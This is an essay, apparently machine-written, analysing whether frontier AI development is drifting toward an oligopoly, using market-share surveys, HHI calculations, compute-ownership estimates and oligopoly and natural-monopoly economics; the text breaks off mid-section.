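# Is AI development drifting toward a small oligopoly? Alliances, access to compute, and the comparison with the aerospace duopoly

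## The claim, and the economics needed to judge it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Some economists and executives expect this market to settle on a few lasting winners, perhaps two to four, and competition officials worry that it will. They reason that hardly anyone can pay for the chips, data centers and electricity that frontier models need, and that access to these resources increasingly depends on investment and supply deals with a few technology giants. The market could end up like the one for large airliners, which Boeing and Airbus have shared since the 1990s.

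The claim is about a trend, so counting today's firms can't settle it. A market with few sellers can still be becoming less concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic, meaning it has very few sellers. But it also counts eight developers whose models offer the best quality available at their price, up from two developers three years earlier.

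In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that AI would have "three, maybe four" players, the same number he sees in cloud computing. He gave the same reason for both industries, which is that a newcomer would need something like $100 billion and a good deal of rare skill, and its entry would reduce the profits that attracted it. He has an interest in the forecast, since his company would presumably be one of the three or four, but the economics still need to be checked on their own terms.

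### The layers of the industry

Four markets form a stack, and firms in each buy from the markets below. The risks in the last column come from the OECD's brief.

| Layer | What it sells | Sellers, for example | Risk to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | Nvidia, AMD | Few suppliers, who may favor some buyers |
| Cloud | Data center capacity for rent | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Providers may bundle services or favor their own AI products |
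| Models | Access to a trained model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Leaders may keep learning faster than others, or ration access to their best models |
| Applications | Chatbots, coding assistants, office software | Microsoft, Google, many smaller firms | Customers may find it hard to leave |

Google works in all four layers. It designs its own AI chips, rents out data centers, trains the Gemini models and builds them into Gmail and its office software. Anthropic has mostly rented the chips and data centers it uses, though it now leases some chips directly and is moving toward dedicated data centers.

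The list could be much longer. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, count electricity, chip factories, lithography machines and engineers as separate markets. They analyze the model market apart from these, partly because the effect of one company owning several layers is hard to predict. Google's chips, for instance, help Google's own models, but they also gave Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, a serious competitor. Treating the model market separately simplifies the analysis, but it leaves out the ties between layers, on which much of the argument for drift depends.

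A frontier developer mainly buys compute from its suppliers, meaning chips, the data centers that house them and the power to run them. Anthropic's accounts, public since October 2026, show that compute was its biggest expense, at $8.95 billion in the first half of the year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that 27% or less of the compute spending went on serving paying customers, and 66% or more on training, research and internal use. Training is a fixed cost. The developer pays it before the first sale, and it is the same for a thousand customers as for a hundred million. The marginal cost of answering one more request is small.

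Developers also commit to this spending years ahead. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic planned to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. About 80% of that is non-cancelable or payable whether or not the company uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware later put the total at roughly $800 billion.

AI developers also need a route to customers. Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. Both companies have also invested in Anthropic, supply its compute and develop rival models.

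### Few sellers, strong or weak competition

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has to watch the others. If one of a country's three or four mobile networks cuts its prices, for example, the others must quickly decide whether to follow. A duopoly has two sellers, like the only two supermarkets in a small town. A barrier to entry is anything that makes it hard or costly for a newcomer to start selling, such as a city's cap on taxi licenses. Market power is the ability to profit by charging more, or offering worse, than competition would allow, as the only kiosk past airport security can with bottled water. Goldstein and Salib use a looser definition, under which one firm or a handful controls the whole market. By that definition, every tight oligopoly has market power, regardless of what it charges or how good its products are.

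A market is contestable when the threat of entry keeps prices down, however few the sellers. The only ice-cream van on a beach cannot charge double if another van can drive up tomorrow and leave again at no loss. Easy exit matters as much as easy entry, because a newcomer that cannot get its money back will hesitate to come, and the existing seller knows it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, took the rise of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as a sign that frontier AI is contestable for anyone willing to spend enough, since xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. But frontier AI is much less contestable than the ice-cream market, because a training run has little resale value once rivals have moved on. Data centers do keep some of their value. xAI has since agreed to supply computing capacity to Anthropic, in contracts that CNA reports could be worth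 up to $84.5 billion through 2029.

Two sellers can be enough to drive price down to cost, and four may not be. Suppose a product sells 100 units when it is free, loses one sale for every dollar added to the price, and costs $10 a unit to make. A lone seller earns the most by charging $55. If two firms sell identical versions and compete on price, one can take all the other's customers by charging $54, the other answers with $53, and the undercutting stops only around $10. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

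The result changes if each firm first commits to a quantity, say by building a factory of a certain size, and then sells its output at whatever price buyers will pay. Under this model, called Cournot competition, the price is $40 with two firms and $28 with four. With *n* firms it is (100 + 10*n*)/(*n* + 1), which gets near $10 only when *n* is large. Firms that compete in the same market year after year may also learn not to undercut each other. If each expects the others to match any price cut at once, none gains by cutting, and the price can stay near $55 without any agreement.

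Even people who expect the same few developers to stay at the top disagree about which of these fits frontier AI. In *Up the Stack* (2026), Narayanan and Kapur expect Bertrand competition because the leading models perform similarly, their makers have similar costs, and customers can switch easily. They think collusion is very unlikely because customers would switch to cheaper models just behind the frontier. Amodei told Patel that he expects Cournot competition, with margins staying above zero, because models differ in style and strengths.

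Recent financial results support Amodei's view for now. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A firm selling at marginal cost would keep nothing. As late as November 2024, Korinek and Vipra had judged competition to be close to Bertrand, citing observers who thought prices barely covered running costs. But Anthropic told investors that it had more demand than compute, and a seller with no spare capacity gains nothing by undercutting its competitors. Narayanan and Kapur regard the shortage as temporary. Their forecast is about a mature industry, so one company's margins during a shortage cannot refute it.

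The industry could drift toward oligopoly even with fierce price competition. If price falls to marginal cost, no firm earns back the fixed cost of training, and the firms with the least funding leave the market. Korinek and Vipra point to the digital platforms of the early 2000s, where only one or a few firms survived after years of rapid entry and heavy losses.

### The argument for drift

In steps, the case runs like this:

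1. Staying at the frontier takes very large fixed spending.
2. Alliances, meaning lasting ties short of a merger between developers and the companies that own chips, data centers and sales channels, decide who gets scarce compute and who reaches customers.
3. Success brings more capital and more computing power, which bring more success.
4. Latecomers cannot catch up cheaply.
5. So the market settles on a few firms, as airliners did.

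Any of the first four can fail while the others hold, and the conclusion suffers differently each time.

The spending is real, but its effect depends on the size of the market. Korinek and Vipra observe that rising training costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, while better models enlarge the market. They find it unclear whether costs or revenue will grow faster. If revenue does, the cost of training a frontier model can keep rising without forcing firms out.

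Alliances raise concerns about favoritism. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that Gail Slater, former head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about a dominant cloud provider giving its own AI products better prices or preferential access to compute. But deals with cloud providers may also keep independent developers in business. Anthropic, for example, buys capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which compete with it. If alliances mostly help newcomers enter the market, the second premise counts against a drift toward oligopoly, although high fixed costs could still produce one without alliances.

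The third premise rests on feedback loops. Korinek and Vipra describe one in which a lab with better internal models does its programming and research faster, finishes the next model sooner and pulls further ahead. Revenue can create a similar loop. Amodei told Patel that a developer with no revenue could not raise funds or sign next year's compute deals. He also said that returns to extra training compute diminish, so each additional dollar improves a model less than the last. If returns diminish fast enough, spending billions more won't give a leader a large enough advantage to keep others out.

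The fourth premise has drawn the most direct criticism. Goldstein and Salib argue that fast followers will keep matching frontier models some months later at a fraction of the cost, and many of these developers give their models away. Two or three firms at the frontier would then have little power over price, because a customer could wait half a year and pay far less. How much this limits prices depends on how many customers would wait. Narayanan and Kapur think that a growing share of uses does not need the best model. They also expect developers to seek profits in applications that customers cannot easily drop, such as software agents that accumulate a company's working knowledge. Market power could then grow in applications while the market for models stayed competitive.

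### Why it matters

Firms with market power tend to sell less at higher prices, and Bologa quotes the economists Fiona Scott Morton and Susan Athey on a "double harm" from AI, in which displaced workers earn less while AI costs more. So far, though, prices have fallen, with the OECD's quality-adjusted index for language models down nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Market power could either slow or speed innovation. Weak competition reduces the incentive to improve a product, but Goldstein and Salib argue that a little market power can pay for research, as a patent does. Political influence is harder to measure. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to steer the officials who oversee it, and Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports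 that Amodei is uneasy about how suddenly power has become concentrated in a few AI companies. More competition could also make AI less safe, since developers in a race may skimp on safety research and release models too early, and officials can watch three companies more easily than thirty. But Vipra and Korinek add that monopoly profits can also pay for faster progress toward more dangerous models, and that a rich, concentrated industry is better able to weaken the rules meant to restrain it. They would have governments keep the market open to new firms and hold developers to safety standards, much as they do public utilities, without trying to set the number of firms.

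## How concentrated frontier AI is, and which way it is moving

How concentrated frontier AI looks depends on the measure. Anthropic may take more than half of what businesses pay for direct access to models, but ChatGPT still dominates among consumers and Google owns the most computing power. Business spending has become more concentrated since mid-2025, and ownership of computing power has gradually done the same since 2024. But more developers sell models that compete on quality and price than did in 2023.

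### Business spending on model access

Companies that build AI into their own software usually pay to use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests and receive answers. The best-known market shares for this business come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that surveys American companies and is an investor in Anthropic. Pejic (2026), in the Fortune commentary *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, cites Menlo's latest report as giving Anthropic 55% of API spending, close to double OpenAI's share, with Google a distant third.

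The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. It is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. Anthropic's 55% contributes 55², or 3,025 points. If OpenAI has 28%, it adds 784. The other 17% adds at most 289, if Google holds all of it. The total therefore lies between 3,809 and 4,098, about the same as in a market with two and a half equal firms.

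The US merger guidelines count a market as highly concentrated above 1,800 points. Five equal firms would score 2,000 and six would score 1,667, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*. The department and the Federal Trade Commission adopted the 1,800-point threshold in 2023, returning to the one they had used before 2010. It is still in force. Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2025) notes that the Trump administration kept the guidelines, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) treats them as current.

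It is legal for a market to be above 1,800 points, but officials presume a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. The companies can try to rebut that presumption. The rise equals twice the product of the two firms' shares, so Anthropic, at 55%, would trigger the presumption by buying a rival with a 1% share (2 × 55 × 1 = 110). An alliance does not change the index, so Google and Anthropic count as independent rivals despite Google's investment.

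Menlo's earlier surveys allow us to track the index over time. Menlo Ventures (2025) gives shares for 2023 and the end of 2025, and Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) gives them for mid-2025. In the table, the low end of each HHI range assumes that the market share not listed by firm is split among many tiny firms, and the high end assumes that one firm holds all of it.

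| | 2023 | Mid-2025 | End of 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 25% | 27% | about 28% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 32% | 40% | 55% |
| Google | 7% | 20% | 21% | at most 17% |
| Everyone else | 31% | 23% | 12% | the rest |
| HHI | 2,693–3,654 | 2,131–2,300 | 2,770–2,914 | 3,809–4,098 |

The index fell while OpenAI was losing half its share, then rose as Anthropic pulled ahead. The 2026 value is above the highest possible value for 2023. The combined share of developers outside the three leaders fell throughout 2024 and 2025, from 31% to 12%. On Menlo's figures, the market is drifting toward a few firms, even though the leading firm has changed.

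OpenAI leads in a competing survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that has invested in it. The firm asked 100 chief information officers about their companies' spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that OpenAI received about 56% of what they spent on models. Menlo had put OpenAI at 27% only weeks before. In both surveys, the leader was a company that the investor had backed. Some of the gap may come from what they counted, since Menlo measured API spending and a16z asked about all model spending, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. The two surveys show nearly the same level of concentration. The executives in a16z's survey expected OpenAI to take 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which gives an HHI of at least 3,457.

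Ramp, which handles corporate cards and bills, uses payment records rather than executives' estimates to track how many of its mostly American customers pay each developer. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April 2026, with 34.4% of customers against 32.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time*. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), which publishes Ramp's figures, put Anthropic at 42.4% and OpenAI at 39.5% in its July update. Many companies pay both, so these percentages are not market shares and can't be used to calculate an HHI. But if both Ramp and Menlo are right, Anthropic has only slightly more customers than OpenAI, so its large lead in spending comes mostly from higher spending per customer.

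Even the ranking of AI companies can depend on the sample. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic. Those figures date from a few months before Anthropic moved ahead in Ramp's data. In a16z's own survey, 81% of companies used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year before. Companies that already use several suppliers can shift their spending between them quickly.

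### What the spending figures leave out

The market looks much less concentrated when measured by use instead of spending. Vercel, which runs a service for switching between different developers' models, publishes both figures for the requests it handles. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic had 65.1% of the spending but only 30% of the tokens, the fragments of text in which developers measure use. Anthropic therefore adds 4,238 points to the HHI by spending but 900 by tokens. The two shares differ because Anthropic charged over four times as much per token as the other developers did on average. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, ranked second by tokens.

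API figures also miss two kinds of use. Pejic points out that Google sells much of its business AI as part of its office software and cloud services, so those sales don't appear as API spending. And a company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers pays no developer. The table shows how much these omissions could matter. It starts from Menlo's 2026 shares, with Google assumed to have 10% and many tiny firms the last 7%, and adds hypothetical amounts of the missing use, valued at what customers would have paid for it.

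| Added to each $100 of API spending | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 28% | 10% | 3,909 |
| $30 of bundled Google AI | 42% | 22% | 31% | 3,201 |
| $100 of bundled Google AI | 28% | 14% | 55% | 3,977 |
| $30 of self-hosted open-weight models | 42% | 22% | 8% | 2,313 |
| $30 of each | 34% | 18% | 25% | 2,113 |

On these assumptions, Google's bundled AI cannot bring the index below about 3,200, whatever its value. It dilutes Anthropic's lead at first, but beyond about $32 for every $100 of API spending, Google's own share grows enough to push the index back up. Self-hosting lowers the index more because it enlarges the market without enlarging any seller, but it would have to be worth about $47 per $100 of API spending to bring the index down to 1,800. If one developer had made all those open-weight models and were credited with their use, the index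 at that level would be about 2,800.

Ramp's data suggest that few American businesses use platforms that offer many developers' models, including open-weight and Chinese ones. Of the companies that bought AI in June 2026, 5.8% used such platforms, up from 4.5% in January. Among these platform users, 96.4% also used OpenAI or Anthropic. Their median AI spending per employee is about 23 times that of the typical AI buyer, so their choices affect the market more than their number suggests. The count would not include models that companies run on their own machines.

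### Consumers and total revenue

OpenAI is in a much stronger position among consumers. It told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users in total, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Pejic considers ChatGPT still dominant but thinks its lead is shrinking fast, because Google can reach people through its search engine and phones. These user numbers can't be converted into an HHI. One person may use several chatbots, and more than nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, so a company's share of users can be very different from its share of sales.

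Anthropic leads in total revenue, which combines what consumers and businesses pay. Its revenue was $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the company filing described in The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026). Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* puts OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion, based on documents the company shared with investors. Both companies were seeking investors at the time. In 2025, OpenAI's revenue was nearly three times Anthropic's, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

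Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. A Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), notes that Anthropic includes the full value of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI includes only its own share of some such sales. This raises Anthropic's reported revenue relative to OpenAI's but probably does not explain its lead. If Amazon's and Google's platforms still bring in 47% of Anthropic's sales, as in 2025, they accounted for about $8 billion of its third-quarter revenue. The two partners would have to keep about 87% of that for Anthropic's remaining revenue to fall to OpenAI's level.

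Anthropic's lead over OpenAI has stopped growing in relative terms. Its revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third and OpenAI's rose about 50%, so Anthropic's revenue was roughly 1.7 times OpenAI's in both quarters. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI earlier, while OpenAI was also growing quickly. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares the companies' run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. OpenAI's tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, while Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in the first seven months of 2026.

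These comparisons cover only two companies. Google's AI revenue is hard to compare with theirs because so much of it comes through other products.

### Who owns the compute, and who uses it

Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch, a research group, bases such estimates on chip sales, company accounts and analysts' reports. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around five million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, and their share has been falling.

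The HHI is fairly low, even though five owners hold 71%. Google's quarter contributes 625 points. If the other four split their 46% equally, they add 529, and the many smaller owners add little, so the total is well under 1,800 and far below the figure for API spending. But a developer looking for compute has fewer choices than this suggests, because Meta has no cloud business and Google needs part of its capacity for its own models, search and advertising. Cloud services as a whole are more concentrated, and the OECD cites an estimate that the top three providers had 74% of that market in 2023. It also cites a 90% share for Nvidia in graphics processing units, the main type of AI chip, which alone adds 8,100 points to that market's HHI.

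OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so ownership figures say little about how developers compare. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates what each one used at the end of 2025, in units of one H100 chip:

| Developer | Compute used | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
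| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.6 million | 0.6–0.7 million |

If these five were the whole market, the HHI would be about 2,200, slightly above the 2,000 for five equal firms. So compute is spread more evenly among leading developers than business spending is. Anthropic has also been catching up with OpenAI. Its compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

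The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI only 10% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of the rest is used for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. The owners of that compute could in principle rent some of it to a new developer or keep it for their own models.

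### From one leader to many developers

Models have become much closer in quality since 2023. When Korinek and Vipra first described the market in September of that year, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, they counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. They relied on LMSYS, a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers to the same request and pick the better one. The scores predicted that OpenAI's best model would beat Google's about 55% of the time and Anthropic's, which ranked fourth among developers, about 58%.

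Sixteen still overstates the number of OpenAI's rivals, because a developer could pass GPT-4 and remain well behind the frontier. The original GPT-4 was 20 months old by then, and the leaderboard scores imply that OpenAI's newest model would have beaten it about 71% of the time.

The OECD's count rose from two developers to eight in three years, but the standard for inclusion changes with the market. Each month, OECD economists compare the language models on sale by price per token and by quality, measured by an index of common tests. They list the models that offer the best quality available at their price or below. Suppose one model scores 90 and costs $10, a second scores 80 and costs $2, and a third scores 75 and costs $3. The first two make the list, but the third does not, because the second is better and cheaper. A developer counts if at least one of its models makes the list.

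The OECD found that developers stay on the list for only a few months before others displace them. The number of developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding also rose, from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. This is good evidence that newcomers can still enter. But a developer can qualify with a modest model at a very low price, so the eight do not all compete for customers who want the best. The method also does not account for sales, so the number of competitive developers could rise while, on Menlo's figures, spending shifted toward three of them. Vercel's data are consistent with this, with many tokens going to cheap models and most of the money to an expensive one.

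The lead has also changed hands, first in quality and later in sales. Anthropic briefly topped the LMSYS leaderboard in March 2024 and Google did in August, though OpenAI soon regained first place. OpenAI was still well ahead in users and revenue in November 2024, but it had fallen behind Anthropic in Menlo's survey by mid-2025, in Ramp's data by April 2026 and in total revenue later that year.

### Two different two-horse races

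Some observers think the contest has already narrowed to two companies, but they disagree about which two. Pejic, who writes about technology investing, chose Anthropic and Google in December 2026. He argues that money largely determines the quality of frontier models. Google can pay from its other businesses and has its own chips, cloud and sales channels, while Anthropic can now raise money on the stock market. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, against Anthropic's $567 million, and he thinks it would have to sell shares at a much lower valuation than its last one.

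Eight days earlier, in the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) had called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI. He found that their best public models were tied on Epoch's capabilities index and that their top models had the same list price. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion. The companies had similar valuations, and each had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute.

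Parekh compared the current standing of two specialist AI companies and left out Google, while Pejic forecast which companies could afford to keep competing. Both can be right about the strengths they describe, which would mean the market has at least three strong competitors. That fits Amodei's forecast of three or four players better than it fits a duopoly like the one in large airliners, where there is no dispute about which two companies lead.

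Their disagreement is weaker evidence against an oligopoly of three or four. Companies can overtake one another while the number of leaders stays small, and neither author includes Meta or xAI among the contenders. Pejic says that both companies lack influence in the market. Meta may yet gain some. In October 2026 it released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal questions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO*. Meta used about as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, by Epoch's estimates, so it has the means to compete. It is unclear whether customers will pay for its models. Its share of business spending was 9% in mid-2025, and by the end of that year its share was too small to put it among Menlo's three leaders.

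## Fixed costs and how many firms a market can hold

Meta has enough computing power to compete at the frontier, but the market may not have room for it if fixed costs keep rising. Some legal scholars and economists go further, arguing that AI tends toward natural monopoly, meaning one firm could supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Frontier AI fits much of that definition, but so do many markets with several sellers. Growing demand could support more developers, unless the leaders spend the extra revenue on outdoing each other.

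### When one firm is cheapest

Economists test for natural monopoly by asking whether costs are subadditive, meaning that one firm can produce the total output for less than two firms could, however they split it. In symbols, C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C(Q) is the cost of producing quantity Q. *Regulation of Natural Monopoly* (Joskow, 2007) explains that the condition must hold at every quantity customers might buy, and that it assumes all firms make the same product.

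Suppose that training a model costs $1 billion and that each answer then costs a tenth of a cent. A single firm can supply a trillion answers for $2 billion, half of it for training. Two firms that supply the same trillion between them spend $3 billion, however they divide the customers, because each has to train its own model. In symbols, the cost to a firm of supplying q answers is C(q) = F + cq, where F is the fixed cost and c is the cost of one more answer. Two firms therefore spend F more than one firm supplying the same total.

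The extra cost of a second firm remains, but it is a smaller share of total costs in a bigger market. At a trillion answers, the second firm raises the industry's costs by 50%. At 100 trillion, it raises them by about 1%, from $101 billion to $102 billion. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is a natural monopoly partly because training costs little compared with total demand. Under the strict definition, low training costs don't rule out a natural monopoly, since one firm would still be slightly cheaper than two. But a 1% saving is a poor reason to want a monopoly, and it would not keep a second firm out.

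The cost of an extra answer may also rise as a firm runs short of capacity. In Joskow's example, a firm's total cost is 1 + q², where q is its output. Its average cost is lowest at one unit, and beyond about 1.4 units two firms can produce the same total more cheaply than one. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic pays more for compute at short notice when demand exceeds the capacity it has booked. But a rival would have to buy compute in the same tight market, so a shortage doesn't by itself make two developers cheaper than one.

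Differences between models are a better reason to doubt that one firm would be cheapest. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and that one model may be better at writing code and another at mathematics. If customers want several models, a single firm would have to build several and would lose much of its cost advantage.

### The case for natural monopoly

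Before ChatGPT existed, the legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that some uses of machine learning may be natural monopolies, especially where systems cost a lot to develop and improve as they gain users. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, he reasons that training is expensive but each query is cheap, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as use grows, which makes such systems "computationally subadditive." He proposes that the government regulate them as it did railways, electric grids and telephone networks.

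He also saw limits to the argument. Most software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and its grid, so duplicating it wastes less. Two song recommendation services could also coexist if one matched songs by genre and the other by lyrics. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) later extended the argument to the AI supply chain, parts of which they already consider monopolies or oligopolies.

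Vipra and Korinek applied the idea to frontier models in 2023. Besides economies of scale, they pointed to economies of scope, which exist when one firm can make several products more cheaply than separate firms could. One model can edit prose, plan holidays and find errors in code, and adapting it to each use costs far less than training it. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate of $130 million for the computing power that went into Google's Gemini Ultra. If adapting such a model cost $1 million per use, one developer could cover ten uses for $140 million. Ten developers that each trained and adapted their own model for one use would spend $1.31 billion in total.

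That saving requires the ten products to share a model, but one company need not sell them all. Nine companies could each sell one product and pay a tenth for access to its model. Vipra and Korinek therefore expected one or a few companies to produce the leading models, many others to adapt them for particular uses, and producers of weaker models to compete intensely. By 2024 they thought rising costs had already helped push some independent developers out. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection AI's staff, and Amazon and Google had made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai.

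Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk (2024), of the research organization RAND, set out a more systematic test in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*. They ask whether the products are alike, whether there are economies of scale and scope, whether firms could recover their costs on leaving the market, and whether a product improves as more people use it. They count data, research and the computing power for training as fixed costs, and the computing power for answering requests as a less significant variable cost.

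A market is more contestable when firms can leave it cheaply, so it matters whether they can recover their costs. Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations* argues that the barrier to entry comes from sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover, and not from economies of scale. Frontier developers have taken on very large sunk costs, including Anthropic's non-cancelable contracts for compute.

All of these analyses rest on evidence from before 2025. Goldstein and Salib object that they predate both the cheap Chinese models that closely followed the frontier and the shift to reinforcement learning, a way of training models by trial and error. Neither development changes the arithmetic of subadditive costs, but they may change the size of the fixed cost and how long a developer can charge more than its imitators.

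### How many firms a market can pay for

Joskow distinguishes the most efficient number of firms from the number that will survive. A market can be a natural monopoly on cost grounds and still hold several firms, as long as each earns enough to cover its own fixed cost.

Take Cournot competition, in which each firm commits to a quantity before it sells. Let the price be a − bQ when the industry sells Q units. With *n* identical firms, each sells (a − c)/(b(n + 1)) units and earns (a − c)/(n + 1) on each of them. Multiplying the two gives its profit before fixed costs, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New firms enter as long as that profit would at least cover F, so entry stops at:

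n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

In the table, a − c is 12. Cutting b from 1 to ¼ quadruples the size of the market, since customers then buy four times as much at any given price.

| | b | F | Firms | Price minus unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fixed cost quadruples | 1 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Demand quadruples as well | ¼ | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Fixed cost quadruples again | ¼ | 64 | 2 | 4 |

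High fixed costs therefore predict few firms, and only very high ones predict a single firm. With b at 1, the market can hold two firms until F rises above 16. The number of firms depends on the fixed cost relative to demand, so the rising cost of developing a frontier model doesn't by itself point to fewer developers. Goldstein and Salib mention airlines as an industry that looks like a natural monopoly but isn't one. In figures reproduced in CORE Econ's *The firm and its customers*, no American airline had more than 18% of its market.

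In every row of the table, one firm could produce the same total output more cheaply. At the starting point, five firms spend 20 on fixed costs where a monopolist would spend 4. Customers gain from the lower price with five firms. They pay 50 less than they would have been willing to pay, compared with 18 less under a monopolist. But the monopolist would make a profit of 32 and the five firms make none, so the combined gain to customers and owners is 50 either way. In this example, the benefit of lower prices exactly offsets the extra fixed costs.

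Goldstein and Salib would count some of that duplication as worthwhile. Experts disagree about how to improve AI, so they think several companies should make large bets, even though most will fail. A regulated monopolist might save money by running one research program, but it could easily choose the wrong one.

The market would hold fewer firms if they competed harder on price. Under Bertrand competition, two developers with identical models could not earn back what they spent on training. A developer that foresees this will stay out if a rival is already in the market, so even as the market grows, it will have only one firm. *Up the Stack* forecasts close price competition among several developers, which leaves open who would pay for research. The money would presumably have to come from the applications built on the models.

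Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate whether demand can support the fixed costs. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and OpenAI's yearly cost of answering requests at around $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025. On those numbers, OpenAI would have had $8 billion left after serving its customers, enough to train eight such models.

OpenAI's accounts look much worse. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that frontier developers lose money and attribute the losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But a developer must keep training new models to stay at the frontier, so the relevant fixed cost includes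 failed experiments and work on the next model, and it can grow as fast as the company's revenue.

### When firms choose their fixed costs

The Cournot formula treats F as given, like the cost of the smallest efficient factory. But in some industries, firms can choose to spend more on research or advertising to win customers. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that in such industries a larger market need not have more firms. A better product earns more when there are more customers, so every firm spends more on quality, which uses up the revenue that could have supported new firms. In the last row of the table, for example, demand and the fixed cost are both higher than in the second row, and there are still two firms.

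A common version of Sutton's model shows when this happens. In it, customers spend a fixed total on the product, firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and a 1% improvement in quality raises a firm's research bill by about γ%. Then *n* firms can cover their costs only if 2(n − 1)²/n is no greater than γ. This limit does not depend on the size of the market. If customers spend twice as much, each firm has twice as much to invest, but a given improvement also brings in twice as much. All the firms therefore double their research spending, and the market can support no more firms than before.

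The number of firms depends instead on how expensive it is to improve quality:

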